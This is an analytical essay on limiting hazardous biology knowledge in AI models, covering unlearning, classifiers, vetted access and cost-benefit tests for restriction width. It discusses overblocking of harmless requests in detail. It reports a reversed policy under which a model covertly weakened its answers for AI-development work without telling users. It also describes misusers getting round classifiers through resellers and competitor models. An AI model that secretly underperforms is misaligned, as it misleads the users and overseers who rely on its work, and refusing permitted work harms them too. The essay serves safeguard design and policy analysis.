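Two papers from October 2026 try to keep unlearning from spreading. One, by Ling and colleagues, changes where the hidden states for hazardous text go. RMU pushes them in a random direction, where later layers can't use them, while the new method, RA², pulls them towards the hidden states of similar ordinary text. On Zephyr-7B, RA² reduced hazardous knowledge about as much as RMU did. When a hazardous question came first, the RA² model answered 42.2% of general knowledge questions correctly, which was better than RMU's 29.5% but still much worse than the original model's 55.9%. When the researchers reversed the direction of the pull and changed nothing else, the model still lost the hazardous knowledge, but its score on this test fell to 24.0%. The damage therefore depends on where the hidden states go as well as on how much the model forgets.

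*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents a method that restricts which changes can be made to a model's weights. The method starts with 2,076 harmless questions, each paired with a similar hazardous one. It records the model's internal activity on the harmless questions, finds the main directions in which that activity varies, and allows only changes at right angles to those directions, much as a drone can change height without moving on a map.

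If the columns of a matrix *V* are the protected directions, the method multiplies any change in the weights, Δ*W*, by *P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ. For activity *h* that lies entirely in the protected directions, *Ph* = 0, so the change has no effect. Ronchetti edited only the last quarter of the layers, where a model has processed the whole question and can better distinguish harmless from hazardous intent. In those layers, 95% of the activity on harmless questions fell within 8% of the available dimensions, which left most dimensions free for changes.

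The main version of the method trains the model to predict hazardous text badly, within these limits. Ronchetti tested it on four small open models.

| Model | Hazardous questions answered, before and after | Accuracy on WMDP's security questions, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
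| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Only Qwen3.5 gave a clearly good result, and even it kept most of the facts. It became more likely to refuse, although its training included no refusals. Ronchetti's explanation is that a model falls back on refusals it already knows when hazardous answers are made less likely. SmolLM3 almost never refused to begin with, which would explain why the method didn't work on it. Granite did lose hazardous knowledge, but its general knowledge declined even more.

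The share of harmless activity to protect also affects how far a restriction spreads. Raising it from 95% to 99% in Granite brought general-knowledge accuracy back up to 43.3%, but also raised accuracy on the security questions to 33.3%.

All four models still answered at least 99.8% of 519 new harmless questions. This is limited reassurance, because the test did not check whether the answers were right. The models had also answered nearly all of the questions before the change. RMU would probably do well on the same test, since its effects on related topics appear more as wrong answers and gibberish than as refusals. Ronchetti did not compare the two methods, and the hazardous training text was about computer security, so it is unclear whether this approach would preserve more knowledge of ordinary virology than RMU does.

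## Safety classifiers and vetted access

Unlearning and refusal training change the model itself, but a safety classifier works outside it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can therefore change what is restricted by retraining only the classifier, and can apply looser restrictions to users it trusts.

### From written rules to a boundary

Anthropic trains its biology classifier on data made from a set of rules it calls a constitution. The rules describe which content to block and which to allow, and they set out harmless uses in detail. Anthropic then adjusts the classifier so that it misses less harmful content, blocks less harmless content, and is harder to get around.

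The training examples matter because rules never cover everything. One rule might allow questions about a patient's blood test, and another might block questions about making a toxin more potent. If a poison centre asks why one snake's venom acts faster than another's, neither rule clearly applies. The classifier can only score such a question by how closely it resembles the training examples, and the score will sometimes be wrong.

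A safety margin compensates for those errors. Suppose the rules put the boundary at a hazard level *b*, and the classifier's score for a request is its true hazard plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the developer can limit misses to 1% of the requests right at the boundary by blocking everything that scores above

*t* = *b* − 2.33σ

The margin is the strip between *t* and *b*, and its width is proportional to the classifier's error. A developer that halves the error can halve the margin and still miss only 1%, but halving the margin without improving the classifier raises the misses to about 12%. Real errors are less regular than this, and people who disguise their requests push the scores down, so a real margin probably needs to be wider than the formula gives.

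Anthropic illustrates its classifier with a diagram in which content runs from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The classifier is supposed to block harmful content and the dual-use content next to it, and Anthropic adds a margin that also blocks some content that is very likely benign. A more accurate classifier reduces the need for the margin, but it doesn't change the policy of blocking dual-use research. This is why Anthropic could later help patients and students much more than virologists.

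### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this narrow blocking was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and models had become better at real scientific tasks.

Its main example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, yet they outperformed specialised protein models. The result is good evidence that such models could speed up gene therapy, but weaker evidence of danger, because shell assembly is, as Anthropic acknowledges, the simplest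 viral trait to predict in this setting.

Fable 5 therefore passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included such a *fallback*, and that figure also counts fallbacks for computer security and for attempts to copy the model. Because the figure is an average over all sessions, people who work on biology could see fallbacks far more often. A biology teacher might see one after almost every question.

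The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the overblocking had become a running joke and that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task. In August one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Jokes and complaints can't show how often harmless requests were blocked, but Anthropic later listed lab results, symptoms and biology lessons among the areas its update would improve, which confirms that the first classifier was catching basic questions.

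Anthropic argued that it would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. This is a fairly good argument, because biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 either way and everyone else got the new model sooner. Those worse off were mainly people in other fields whose work touched on biology, such as a programmer whose session stopped halfway through a job for a hospital.

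The argument depends on the restriction being temporary. It was temporary for basic questions, and Fable 5 ran under the launch rules for only about 40 days because the export directive took it offline for much of June. But professional biologists were still waiting in September.

### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic switched to the new classifier, which had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the rules, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and produced new training data. Fable 5 could now help doctors with more clinical work, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology, and molecular design to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the biology fallback. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

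Anthropic has described the 85% in two ways. In August, it said all biology fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, it said the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure includes requests the classifier was right to flag, while the September figure leaves out harmless questions in advanced subjects, where the update may have helped much less.

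Anthropic has not published how many harmful requests each version misses, and neither figure measures this. If the update mainly reduced the margin, misses near the boundary could have risen severalfold, as in the example above. Anthropic says the new version still "generally" catches such content, which could mean a miss rate of 1% or 10%.

Anthropic disclosed more about computer security than about biology. At launch it reported that an outside partner had sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and that the model had complied with none of them. Neither announcement gave such a figure for biology. A single percentage would reveal very little to attackers, though there is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since they would show where the boundary lies. The percentage would still need careful interpretation, because a classifier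 can catch every obvious request in a test and miss the disguised ones that matter most.

The announcements also left out the number of fallbacks, the share that were harmless, and the size of the margin. Without the number of fallbacks, outsiders can't tell how many people an 85% reduction helped.

### What a weaker model still provides

Honest users lose less when a request falls back to a weaker model than when it is refused, because they still get an answer from a capable model. Malicious users get an answer too, so a fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model is much less useful for doing harm. Anthropic judged in August that Opus 5 met this condition.

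The difference between the two kinds of model can shrink quickly. Anthropic has published scores for a task in which a model has 24 hours to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common first step in making a drug. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to vetted users in September, scored 79.1%. By November, Opus 5.5, from the line of models that Anthropic uses for fallbacks, had surpassed it, scoring 82.6% with its safeguards off, and the new Mythos 5.2 had scored 85.1%.

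These scores measure skill at designing drugs, not weapons, so they don't measure danger. But if more hazardous skills improve at a similar rate, Anthropic will have to restrict its Opus models further or accept that fallbacks provide more uplift. The public versions of Opus evidently already have some biology restrictions, since Anthropic offers vetted scientists a more permissive version.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 kept the same arrangement in November. In its description of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic mentions no change in the biology that the public version will discuss. It reports that on a set of research tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This small gap suggests that the safeguards don't affect most computational research, although the gap would presumably be much larger on virology tasks.

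### Scope by field, by activity and by detail

Anthropic defines the restricted part of biology mostly by field, but in computer security it has begun to define the restriction by activity. Since September, Fable has been able to find flaws in software but not to write code that exploits them. This change and more precise classifiers cut interventions by the security safeguards by about 60% per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Some defensive work remains restricted, such as testing a network by attacking it.

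A boundary based on activity would also suit biology, though it would be hard to draw. A virologist could ask how a virus enters a cell but not how to make it enter more effectively. However, vaccine and gene therapy researchers sometimes need to know how to improve entry, and a series of permitted questions about how entry works may lead to the same information.

OpenAI's restrictions seem to depend more on the level of detail. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI describes its standard approach as conservative in dual-use cases and admits that it creates "high friction" for some researchers. Approved customers get more detailed responses in dual-use areas, which implies that other users get general ones. Even for approved customers, OpenAI blocks answers associated with weaponisation or "other acute risks". OpenAI does not list the dual-use areas there or say how much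 detail is too much.

Judging by its model's behaviour in the *BioTIER* tests, Google's filter probably covers much less ordinary biology than Fable 5's launch classifier did. The filter, which sits outside the model, made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse more of the dangerous questions and barely affected its answers to harmless ones. About a quarter of the dangerous questions still got through.

These differences weaken the case for the widest restrictions. A student or an attacker whom Fable 5 turned away in June could ask another company's model the same question. Anthropic would reply that Fable 5 was more capable than the alternatives, so its answers were more useful to both. That is reasonable for a model well ahead of its competitors, but such a lead may last only a few months.

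### How vetted access works

A classifier that reads only text has to treat a vaccine researcher and an impostor alike if they type the same words. Vetted access adds evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check or an employer's confirmation.

Suppose that 100 in every million users are malicious, and that a check admits 80% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. If everyone applied, about 6 in every million admitted users would be malicious, one-sixteenth of the original rate. The developer could then allow far more questions at the same overall risk. These numbers are invented, and the real improvement would probably be smaller, because people who badly want the restricted answers are more likely to apply than the average user.

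Anthropic's plans for vetted access have become more cautious. At launch, it intended to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed in partnership with the US government, instead gives them Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. These safeguards still restrict vetted scientists, but they cover less than the safeguards for other users. The programme had its first participants by late August. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of American organisations, and by November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

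The table below compares this programme with OpenAI's and with a 2025 proposal that would sort users more finely.

| Scheme | Who can get access | What opens up | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme | Vetted life scientists and their organisations | Professional biology on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Other safeguards, such as those for computer security |
| OpenAI's programme | Selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | Weaponisation and other acute risks |
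| Wybitul's proposal | Anyone with the right credential for a category | That category of content | Categories that need a different credential |

OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. These criteria are sensible, but they describe the institution more than the individual user.

### Matching content to credentials

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed that developers divide sensitive knowledge into categories and require a suitable credential for each. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone can access basic knowledge, but users need an identity check to get laboratory protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins.

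When the model produces an answer, the system classifies it and checks whether the user has the credential for that category. If the answer is clearly restricted and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and tells the user which check would unlock it. If the classification is uncertain, the system can answer but keep a more detailed record and send the exchange for review. Because the system has several possible responses instead of a single threshold, a doubtful classification inconveniences an honest user less.

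The proposal is partly a response to the combination problem. Current systems answer the ordinary-looking pieces of a dangerous question because each could easily be innocent. Under Wybitul's scheme, users would need a credential by default to get those answers, so careful wording would no longer be enough.

Wybitul considers three ways to build this. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, which is secure but impractical with dozens of versions. It could use an outside classifier, which is quick to install but may be less capable than the model it checks. It could also store each category of knowledge in a removable part of the model, so that anyone who kept that part from activating to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it. The third option was only theoretical in 2025, but the modular training described earlier has since shown that something similar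 can work.

The argument for the scheme is strongest where a developer already refuses a request. Adding a way to get verified can then only help honest users, since those who ignore it are no worse off. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer if the checks deter the great majority of attackers. Checks would probably deter opportunists, but any check strict enough to stop a well-funded group will also stop many honest scientists.

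Another possible drawback is that vetted access makes a developer more comfortable with broad restrictions on the public. Anthropic has said it will use trusted access to close the gap for professional biologists, which gives it less reason to reopen virology to everyone else.

Requiring credentials for questions that models now answer is harder to justify. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries to Anthropic's models. By comparison, one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5%. But those wrong refusals may be spread across many subjects, while the 0.85% would fall entirely on people who ask about pathogens. Many of them would be patients, and someone with HIV has good reason not to show identification before asking about it. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and recommends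 keeping records in ways that preserve privacy.

The example categories also show how hard questions are to sort. One of Wybitul's questions is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question goes in the highest category because the answer could help someone design a vaccine or a virus that escapes immunity, but immunology students also have to study it. A biosafety certificate shows that someone knows how to handle a pathogen safely, which most of those students will never do, and it is almost no evidence of whether the holder intends harm.

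### Four applicants

A graduate student in a large American laboratory should be one of the easier cases. Anthropic has a discounted plan for scientists in which it verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its other researchers. The plan did not unlock restricted biology, but vetted access could delegate the decision in the same way. A proposal for export control would similarly have let "trusted entities" decide which of their employees could see a technology. Delegation would give the student access within days of joining, but a student without a willing supervisor would get none, even for a good project. The developer would also have to trust a professor who may barely know the newest member of the group.

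A small foreign laboratory has a much harder time. One in Nigeria that wanted to design a vaccine against Lassa fever, a dangerous viral disease common in the region, would need vetted access for almost all of the project, because both virology and molecular design are restricted for the public. It could not have used Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic had not yet opened access outside the United States. OpenAI requires a service agreement and accepts requests through a customer's account representative, which a laboratory of five people is unlikely to have. Under Wybitul's scheme, it might have no certificate that the developer recognises. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving such users by hand in the meantime, which is sensible but slow.

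The laboratory would probably use a less restricted model instead, since most models in the *BioTIER* tests answered nearly all the harmless questions. The restriction would then prevent no harm and might lower the quality of the vaccine work. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to add international partners. Speed matters a great deal here, because many of the diseases for which this research is most needed are concentrated far from the institutions that are easiest to verify.

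Independent researchers can prove who they are, and an identity check costs less than $2, but they have no employer to confirm their purpose. OpenAI's programme excludes them because it admits only institutions. Anthropic may admit some. It wrote in September that Mythos 5.1 was for vetted "individuals and organizations", and it invites life sciences researchers to apply for Mythos 5.2. However, it says it currently provides access to a set of vetted organisations. A developer could look at an applicant's publications and ask for references, but that takes staff time for each person and favours people who used to work at an institution over those who never did.

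All three applicants are honest, and the checks exclude them mostly because they lack paperwork. But a malicious insider, such as a scientist at a respected institute who wants to build a weapon, has the right identity, employer and biosafety training, and could describe a legitimate project that needs the same answers.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, reported on cases that Anthropic had published in September. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* more cautiously called the weapons work "possible". That caution is a reminder that intent is hard to establish even after a developer has investigated. Relying on credentials also carries risk, since American investigators traced the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks to what was presumably a federal laboratory.

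Vetting therefore has to come with restrictions that apply to everyone and monitoring after admission. Both companies keep some safeguards for approved users. Anthropic's 30-day storage of conversations covers Mythos models by default, so the company can look for worrying patterns among vetted users too. Knowing that their real name is attached to every question may also deter some insiders.

Privacy makes this monitoring harder. Anthropic is introducing a system for business customers that keeps conversations on the customer's own cloud storage. Automated checks still run on them, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. That works well when a dishonest employee has honest colleagues, but not if the whole organisation is a front or the insider is in charge of reviews.

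Vetted access also works poorly against well-resourced groups, including states with weapons programmes, which were one of the threats that led Anthropic to restrict biology so widely. These groups are the most able to set up a plausible laboratory or recruit someone inside a real one. Vetting is much better at keeping out lone amateurs, who have fewer ways to fake an institution and would gain less from expert-level answers because they lack the skill to use them.

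### Telling users about a restriction

When Fable 5 passes a biology question to a weaker model, the user sees a notice. At launch, if Fable 5 detected work on building cutting-edge AI systems, it would still answer but would make its answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this hidden restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document that covered the visible restrictions at length. It later walked back the policy, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

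Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that they would keep it from helping the people most willing to break its terms of use. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, pointed out that the limits could also affect scientists who build AI systems to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

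The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make these safeguards visible too. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A serious argument for hiding a restriction is that attackers who see a block know they have reached the boundary, so they can reword the question and try again. Smugglers can learn from published export warning signs in the same way. If the model just gives a worse answer, an attacker may never realise that it could have done better.

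An honest user may not realise that an answer has been deliberately weakened either, which could be dangerous in biology. A scientist who trusts such an answer may spend months on an experiment that was never going to work, or follow poor advice about handling a pathogen. Hidden restrictions are also harder to correct. Users could complain about Fable 5's biology fallbacks because they could see them, whereas people affected by a hidden limit would probably blame themselves or the model. The developer would then hear little about false positives, and outside researchers testing the model would mistake the restriction for a lack of ability.

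For these reasons, a visible fallback seems better even though it gives attackers some information. The developer can limit what they learn by saying that a restriction applied but not which words triggered it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, warns users that real-time safeguards may "block or limit certain outputs". This general warning is useful before signing up, but a scientist reading an answer needs to know whether the safeguards limited that particular answer. Wybitul's proposed message would also name the credential needed to unlock the answer, so an honest user would know what to do next.

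## Choosing the width: weighing lost work against leakage

Users who can see a restriction can complain that it is too wide. A developer can learn from these complaints what honest people lose, but not how much harm the restriction prevents, and has to estimate both to decide which related topics to cover. One reasonable test is to extend a restriction to a related topic only if the expected harm this prevents exceeds the legitimate value it destroys. The expected harm prevented is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do.

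### A test with invented numbers

Honest users make *N* requests a year about a topic, and each answer is worth *v* dollars to them. A catastrophe would cost *L* dollars, and blocking the topic would lower the yearly chance of one by *d*. Blocking then pays if

*d* × *L* > *N* × *v*, or equivalently *d* > *Nv*/*L*

Here *L* is $100 billion, a figure OpenAI's safety framework uses in its definition of "severe harm" (Righetti 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*). The requests and values below are invented. Topic A is narrow, perhaps research on enhanced pathogens, and topic B is broad, perhaps the whole of virology.

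| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests a year | 100,000 | 50 million |
| Value of each | $20 | $5 |
| Value lost if the topic is blocked | $2 million | $250 million |
| Smallest cut in the yearly chance that justifies blocking | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 400 |
| The same, if a weaker model keeps 90% of the value | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Blocking topic B outright is justified only if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least 0.25 percentage points. If the chance was below 0.25% to begin with, blocking topic B would not be justified even if it stopped every attack. For topic A, the required reduction is only 0.002 percentage points.

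The last row shows why developers like to pass questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them, but it overstates the benefit because attackers get the weaker model too. If that model also gave attackers 90% of the help, the restriction would prevent only a tenth as much harm, which would cancel the gain from losing less legitimate work. Anthropic thinks Opus 5, its substitute for Fable 5 in biology, is much less useful to attackers. Even so, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone who reached Opus 5 through an unauthorised reseller and used it to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research, including the experimental design, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

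The right width also depends on how large the catastrophe could be. Righetti considers a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

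The $100 billion in this case is the average harm per year, so dividing it by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic gives about $12 trillion per epidemic. At that cost, blocking topic B is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance by about 1 in 47,000, which is one four-hundredth of the added risk. A developer who believes Righetti's scenario will find wide boundaries easy to justify.

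### What the test leaves out

The test considers topics one at a time, but the benefit of blocking one can depend on whether another is blocked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers can get what they need through either of two topics, each worth $50 million a year to honest users. Blocking only one might cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by just 1 in 10,000, a benefit of $10 million, because attackers would use the other. Each topic therefore fails the test on its own. Blocking both might cut the chance by 1 in 500, a benefit of $200 million for a loss of $100 million, so together they pass. If attackers instead need both topics, blocking either is enough, and blocking the other as well loses honest users another $50 million a year without reducing the risk further.

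Safeguards outside the model interact with restrictions in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% with three measures combined, none of which widens the list of restricted topics: developers keep such models proprietary, they make the models' safeguards harder to get around, and companies that sell synthetic DNA have to screen customers and orders. Nobody can divide that reduction neatly between the measures, because a restriction on models achieves less when attackers can't buy the DNA anyway.

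A restriction can also raise the risk by slowing defensive research. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a Gates Foundation institute, reported that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model at the start of nearly every session, even when the input was "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

Losses like this matter more because epidemics can also start without an attacker. If a natural pandemic costing $100 billion has a 1 in 50 chance of starting each year, and slower vaccine research makes it 5% more costly, the expected loss is $100 million a year. To offset that, a restriction would have to cut the yearly chance of an equally costly attack by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented too, but a natural pandemic is probably much more likely than a deliberate one, so even a small delay to defensive work could outweigh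 a large reduction in the risk of attack.

Users can also move to less restricted models. If 80% of attackers would get equally good help elsewhere, blocking a topic prevents only a fifth as much harm. But if 80% of honest users also move without losing anything, the lost work falls to a fifth too, and the test gives the same answer as before. The answer can change if one group moves more easily, and that group may well be the attackers. Hospitals and drug companies often let their staff use only approved software. Anthropic's threat report describes one platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

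Blocking requests can still be worthwhile when users move elsewhere, if the tools they move to are much weaker. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu did all the work on two of the company's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such requests. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

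### How little anyone knows about the probabilities

The hardest number to find is *d*. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and successful forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

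At a cost of $1 trillion, blocking topic B has to lower the yearly chance by 0.025 percentage points.

- For someone who puts the risk at 1%, that is a fortieth of it, which a restriction might plausibly achieve.
- For someone at the median, it is about a twelfth.
- For someone who puts the risk at 0.005%, it is five times the entire risk, so blocking topic B can't pay.

Topic A needs a cut of only 0.0002 points, 4% of the lowest of these three estimates. The case for blocking a small, dangerous topic therefore holds despite most of the disagreement between forecasts, but the case for blocking a broad one depends on which forecast is right. All three shares are somewhat too low because the forecasts include laboratory accidents, which restricting AI models would do little to prevent.

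New evidence has changed these estimates only slightly. When 65 of the respondents learned that AI had not significantly helped novices in Active Site's laboratory trial, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answer. Before the trial, the median respondent expected 27% of the people with AI to finish the core tasks, but 5% did.

Experts have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI would not match the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Opinions differ most about the worst outcomes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament discussed in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the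 median top forecaster put it at 0.01%.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) quotes a participant at a 2025 meeting who pointed out that policy that year was based on research published in 2024 about models built in 2022. When the numbers are this uncertain, people tend to rely on general arguments about how cautious to be.

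### The case for a wide boundary

In 2025 Anthropic favoured a narrow boundary. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. By 2026 Anthropic's assessments showed that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, and the company became the main advocate of a wide boundary, at least at launch.

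Anthropic's central argument is that blocking a harmless question is a less serious error than leaking dangerous knowledge, because a developer can unblock the question next month but nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads. This is persuasive, although some of the losses from blocking are permanent too, since unblocking a question later doesn't help a patient who died before a treatment arrived. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, goes further. He wrote on X that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity" (Fortune, 2026). He was objecting to limits on AI development, but the argument applies at least as well to biology. Anthropic's best answer is that one engineered pandemic could set science back further than years of restrictions, which holds if the restrictions make such a pandemic noticeably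 less likely.

Dangerous requests also tend to look like ordinary science. Campbell reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said nobody announces a plan to kill everyone the way a comic-book villain would. Sometimes even the person asking doesn't know the work is for weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A restriction on a whole subject doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intent.

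Anthropic's cases give this argument moderate support. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In two other cases, researchers in state programmes used Claude to design toxins and venom compounds that could become either medicines or weapons. The classifier mostly let this work through, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm.

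But Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that scientists doing risky research want to use Claude, which is weaker than evidence that someone used it to build a weapon.

A wider boundary may also fail to catch disguised requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them, using 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. The models missed many hazards and refused a significant share of the routine work. They responded more to wording than to biology, so an alarming keyword could trigger a refusal while a hazard hidden in a protein file went unnoticed. Adding keywords to such a system would refuse more honest requests and stop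 few careful attackers. Fable 5's launch rules avoided much of this problem by covering nearly all biology, but Anthropic accepted the lost work for only two months.

That short period is a reason to start wide, because a developer can release a model quickly and refine the boundary afterwards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A temporary restriction doesn't pass the test more easily, since two months of blocking loses a sixth of a year's value and prevents only a sixth of a year's risk, but it does give the developer time to study real requests. The developer may stop refining the boundary too early, however. Once patients and students can use the model again, most of the complaints end, and the virologists who remain blocked are too few to put much pressure on the company.

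### The case for a narrow boundary

SecureBio, which built the *BioTIER* question set, argues that only a tiny fraction of biology needs restricting. *BioTIER* divides biology into three parts. Developers should keep the most dangerous part, which includes ways to evade the screening of DNA orders, out of training data, and models should refuse to discuss it with general users. The second part is dual-use research, on which vetted scientists could get detailed help. Models should never refuse to discuss the rest, which includes general questions about risky subjects.

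Supporters of narrow boundaries point out that attackers are extremely rare, so nearly everyone a wide restriction blocks is harmless. Righetti's model assumes that about 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make a dangerous virus in a given year, and about a tenth as many per million among other science and engineering graduates. The test already accounts for this, because rare attackers make *d* small. In Righetti's scenario, however, AI raises the number of people able to engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000, so even very rare intent becomes a serious risk. The rarity of attackers is therefore a stronger argument against blocking a topic with millions of honest users than against blocking one with few.

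Another argument, made by David Bray in *Biological Smoke Detectors*, is that attackers can go elsewhere. Bray ran information technology for the US government's bioterrorism preparedness programme during the 2001 anthrax attacks. Criminals already sell unrestricted models such as WormGPT, and he expects restrictions on commercial AI to drive misuse to places where nobody can watch it. He also thinks knowledge is not the main obstacle, since reading how to transplant a liver doesn't make someone a surgeon.

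The best reply to Bray's argument is that people go to a lot of trouble to reach the restricted models. In Anthropic's cases, they used resellers, disguised locations and accounts under invented names, which would make little sense if free alternatives were as good. Criminals mostly use WormGPT for phishing and malware, so its existence is little evidence that expert help in virology is available elsewhere. Bray's argument will become stronger whenever open models catch up, and a developer should then narrow its restrictions, because they will block as much legitimate work as before and prevent less harm.

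An anonymous biologist makes a related case in Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. According to Summarised Essays' *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), the biologist wants Anthropic to prove that AI has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit before restricting anything, and argues that slow experiments, not a shortage of ideas, hold biology back. Demanding proof is reasonable for most technologies, but the clearest proof that AI can help cause a pandemic would be a pandemic it helped cause. The point about slow experiments supports both sides. If AI can't speed up laboratory work, it helps attackers less, but honest scientists also lose less when a model refuses to help them.

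Wide boundaries also leave less attention for serious dangers, which was McGeorge Bundy's point about guarding toothbrushes and diamonds with equal zeal. In the invented example from the start, the classifier blocked about 10,000 harmless questions a day to catch 90 harmful ones at the narrower setting, and about 100,000 to catch 99 at the wider one. An investigator reading 1,000 blocked questions a day would find about nine harmful ones at the narrower setting and one at the wider. False alarms also wear people down. The Federation of American Scientists describes how BioWatch, a US system that samples city air for biological weapons, kept reacting to natural microbes until officials lost trust in it.

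A developer can partly avoid this by blocking widely but investigating only the most worrying requests, as Anthropic did when it followed up the chikungunya application because of its content and the military institute. BioWatch also points to a risk in Bray's proposal to shift effort from restricting AI to testing wastewater and air for new pathogens. Such systems would also help against natural outbreaks, which is a good reason to build them, but they produce false alarms too and detect an attack only after it has begun.

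### How far the comparison with export control goes

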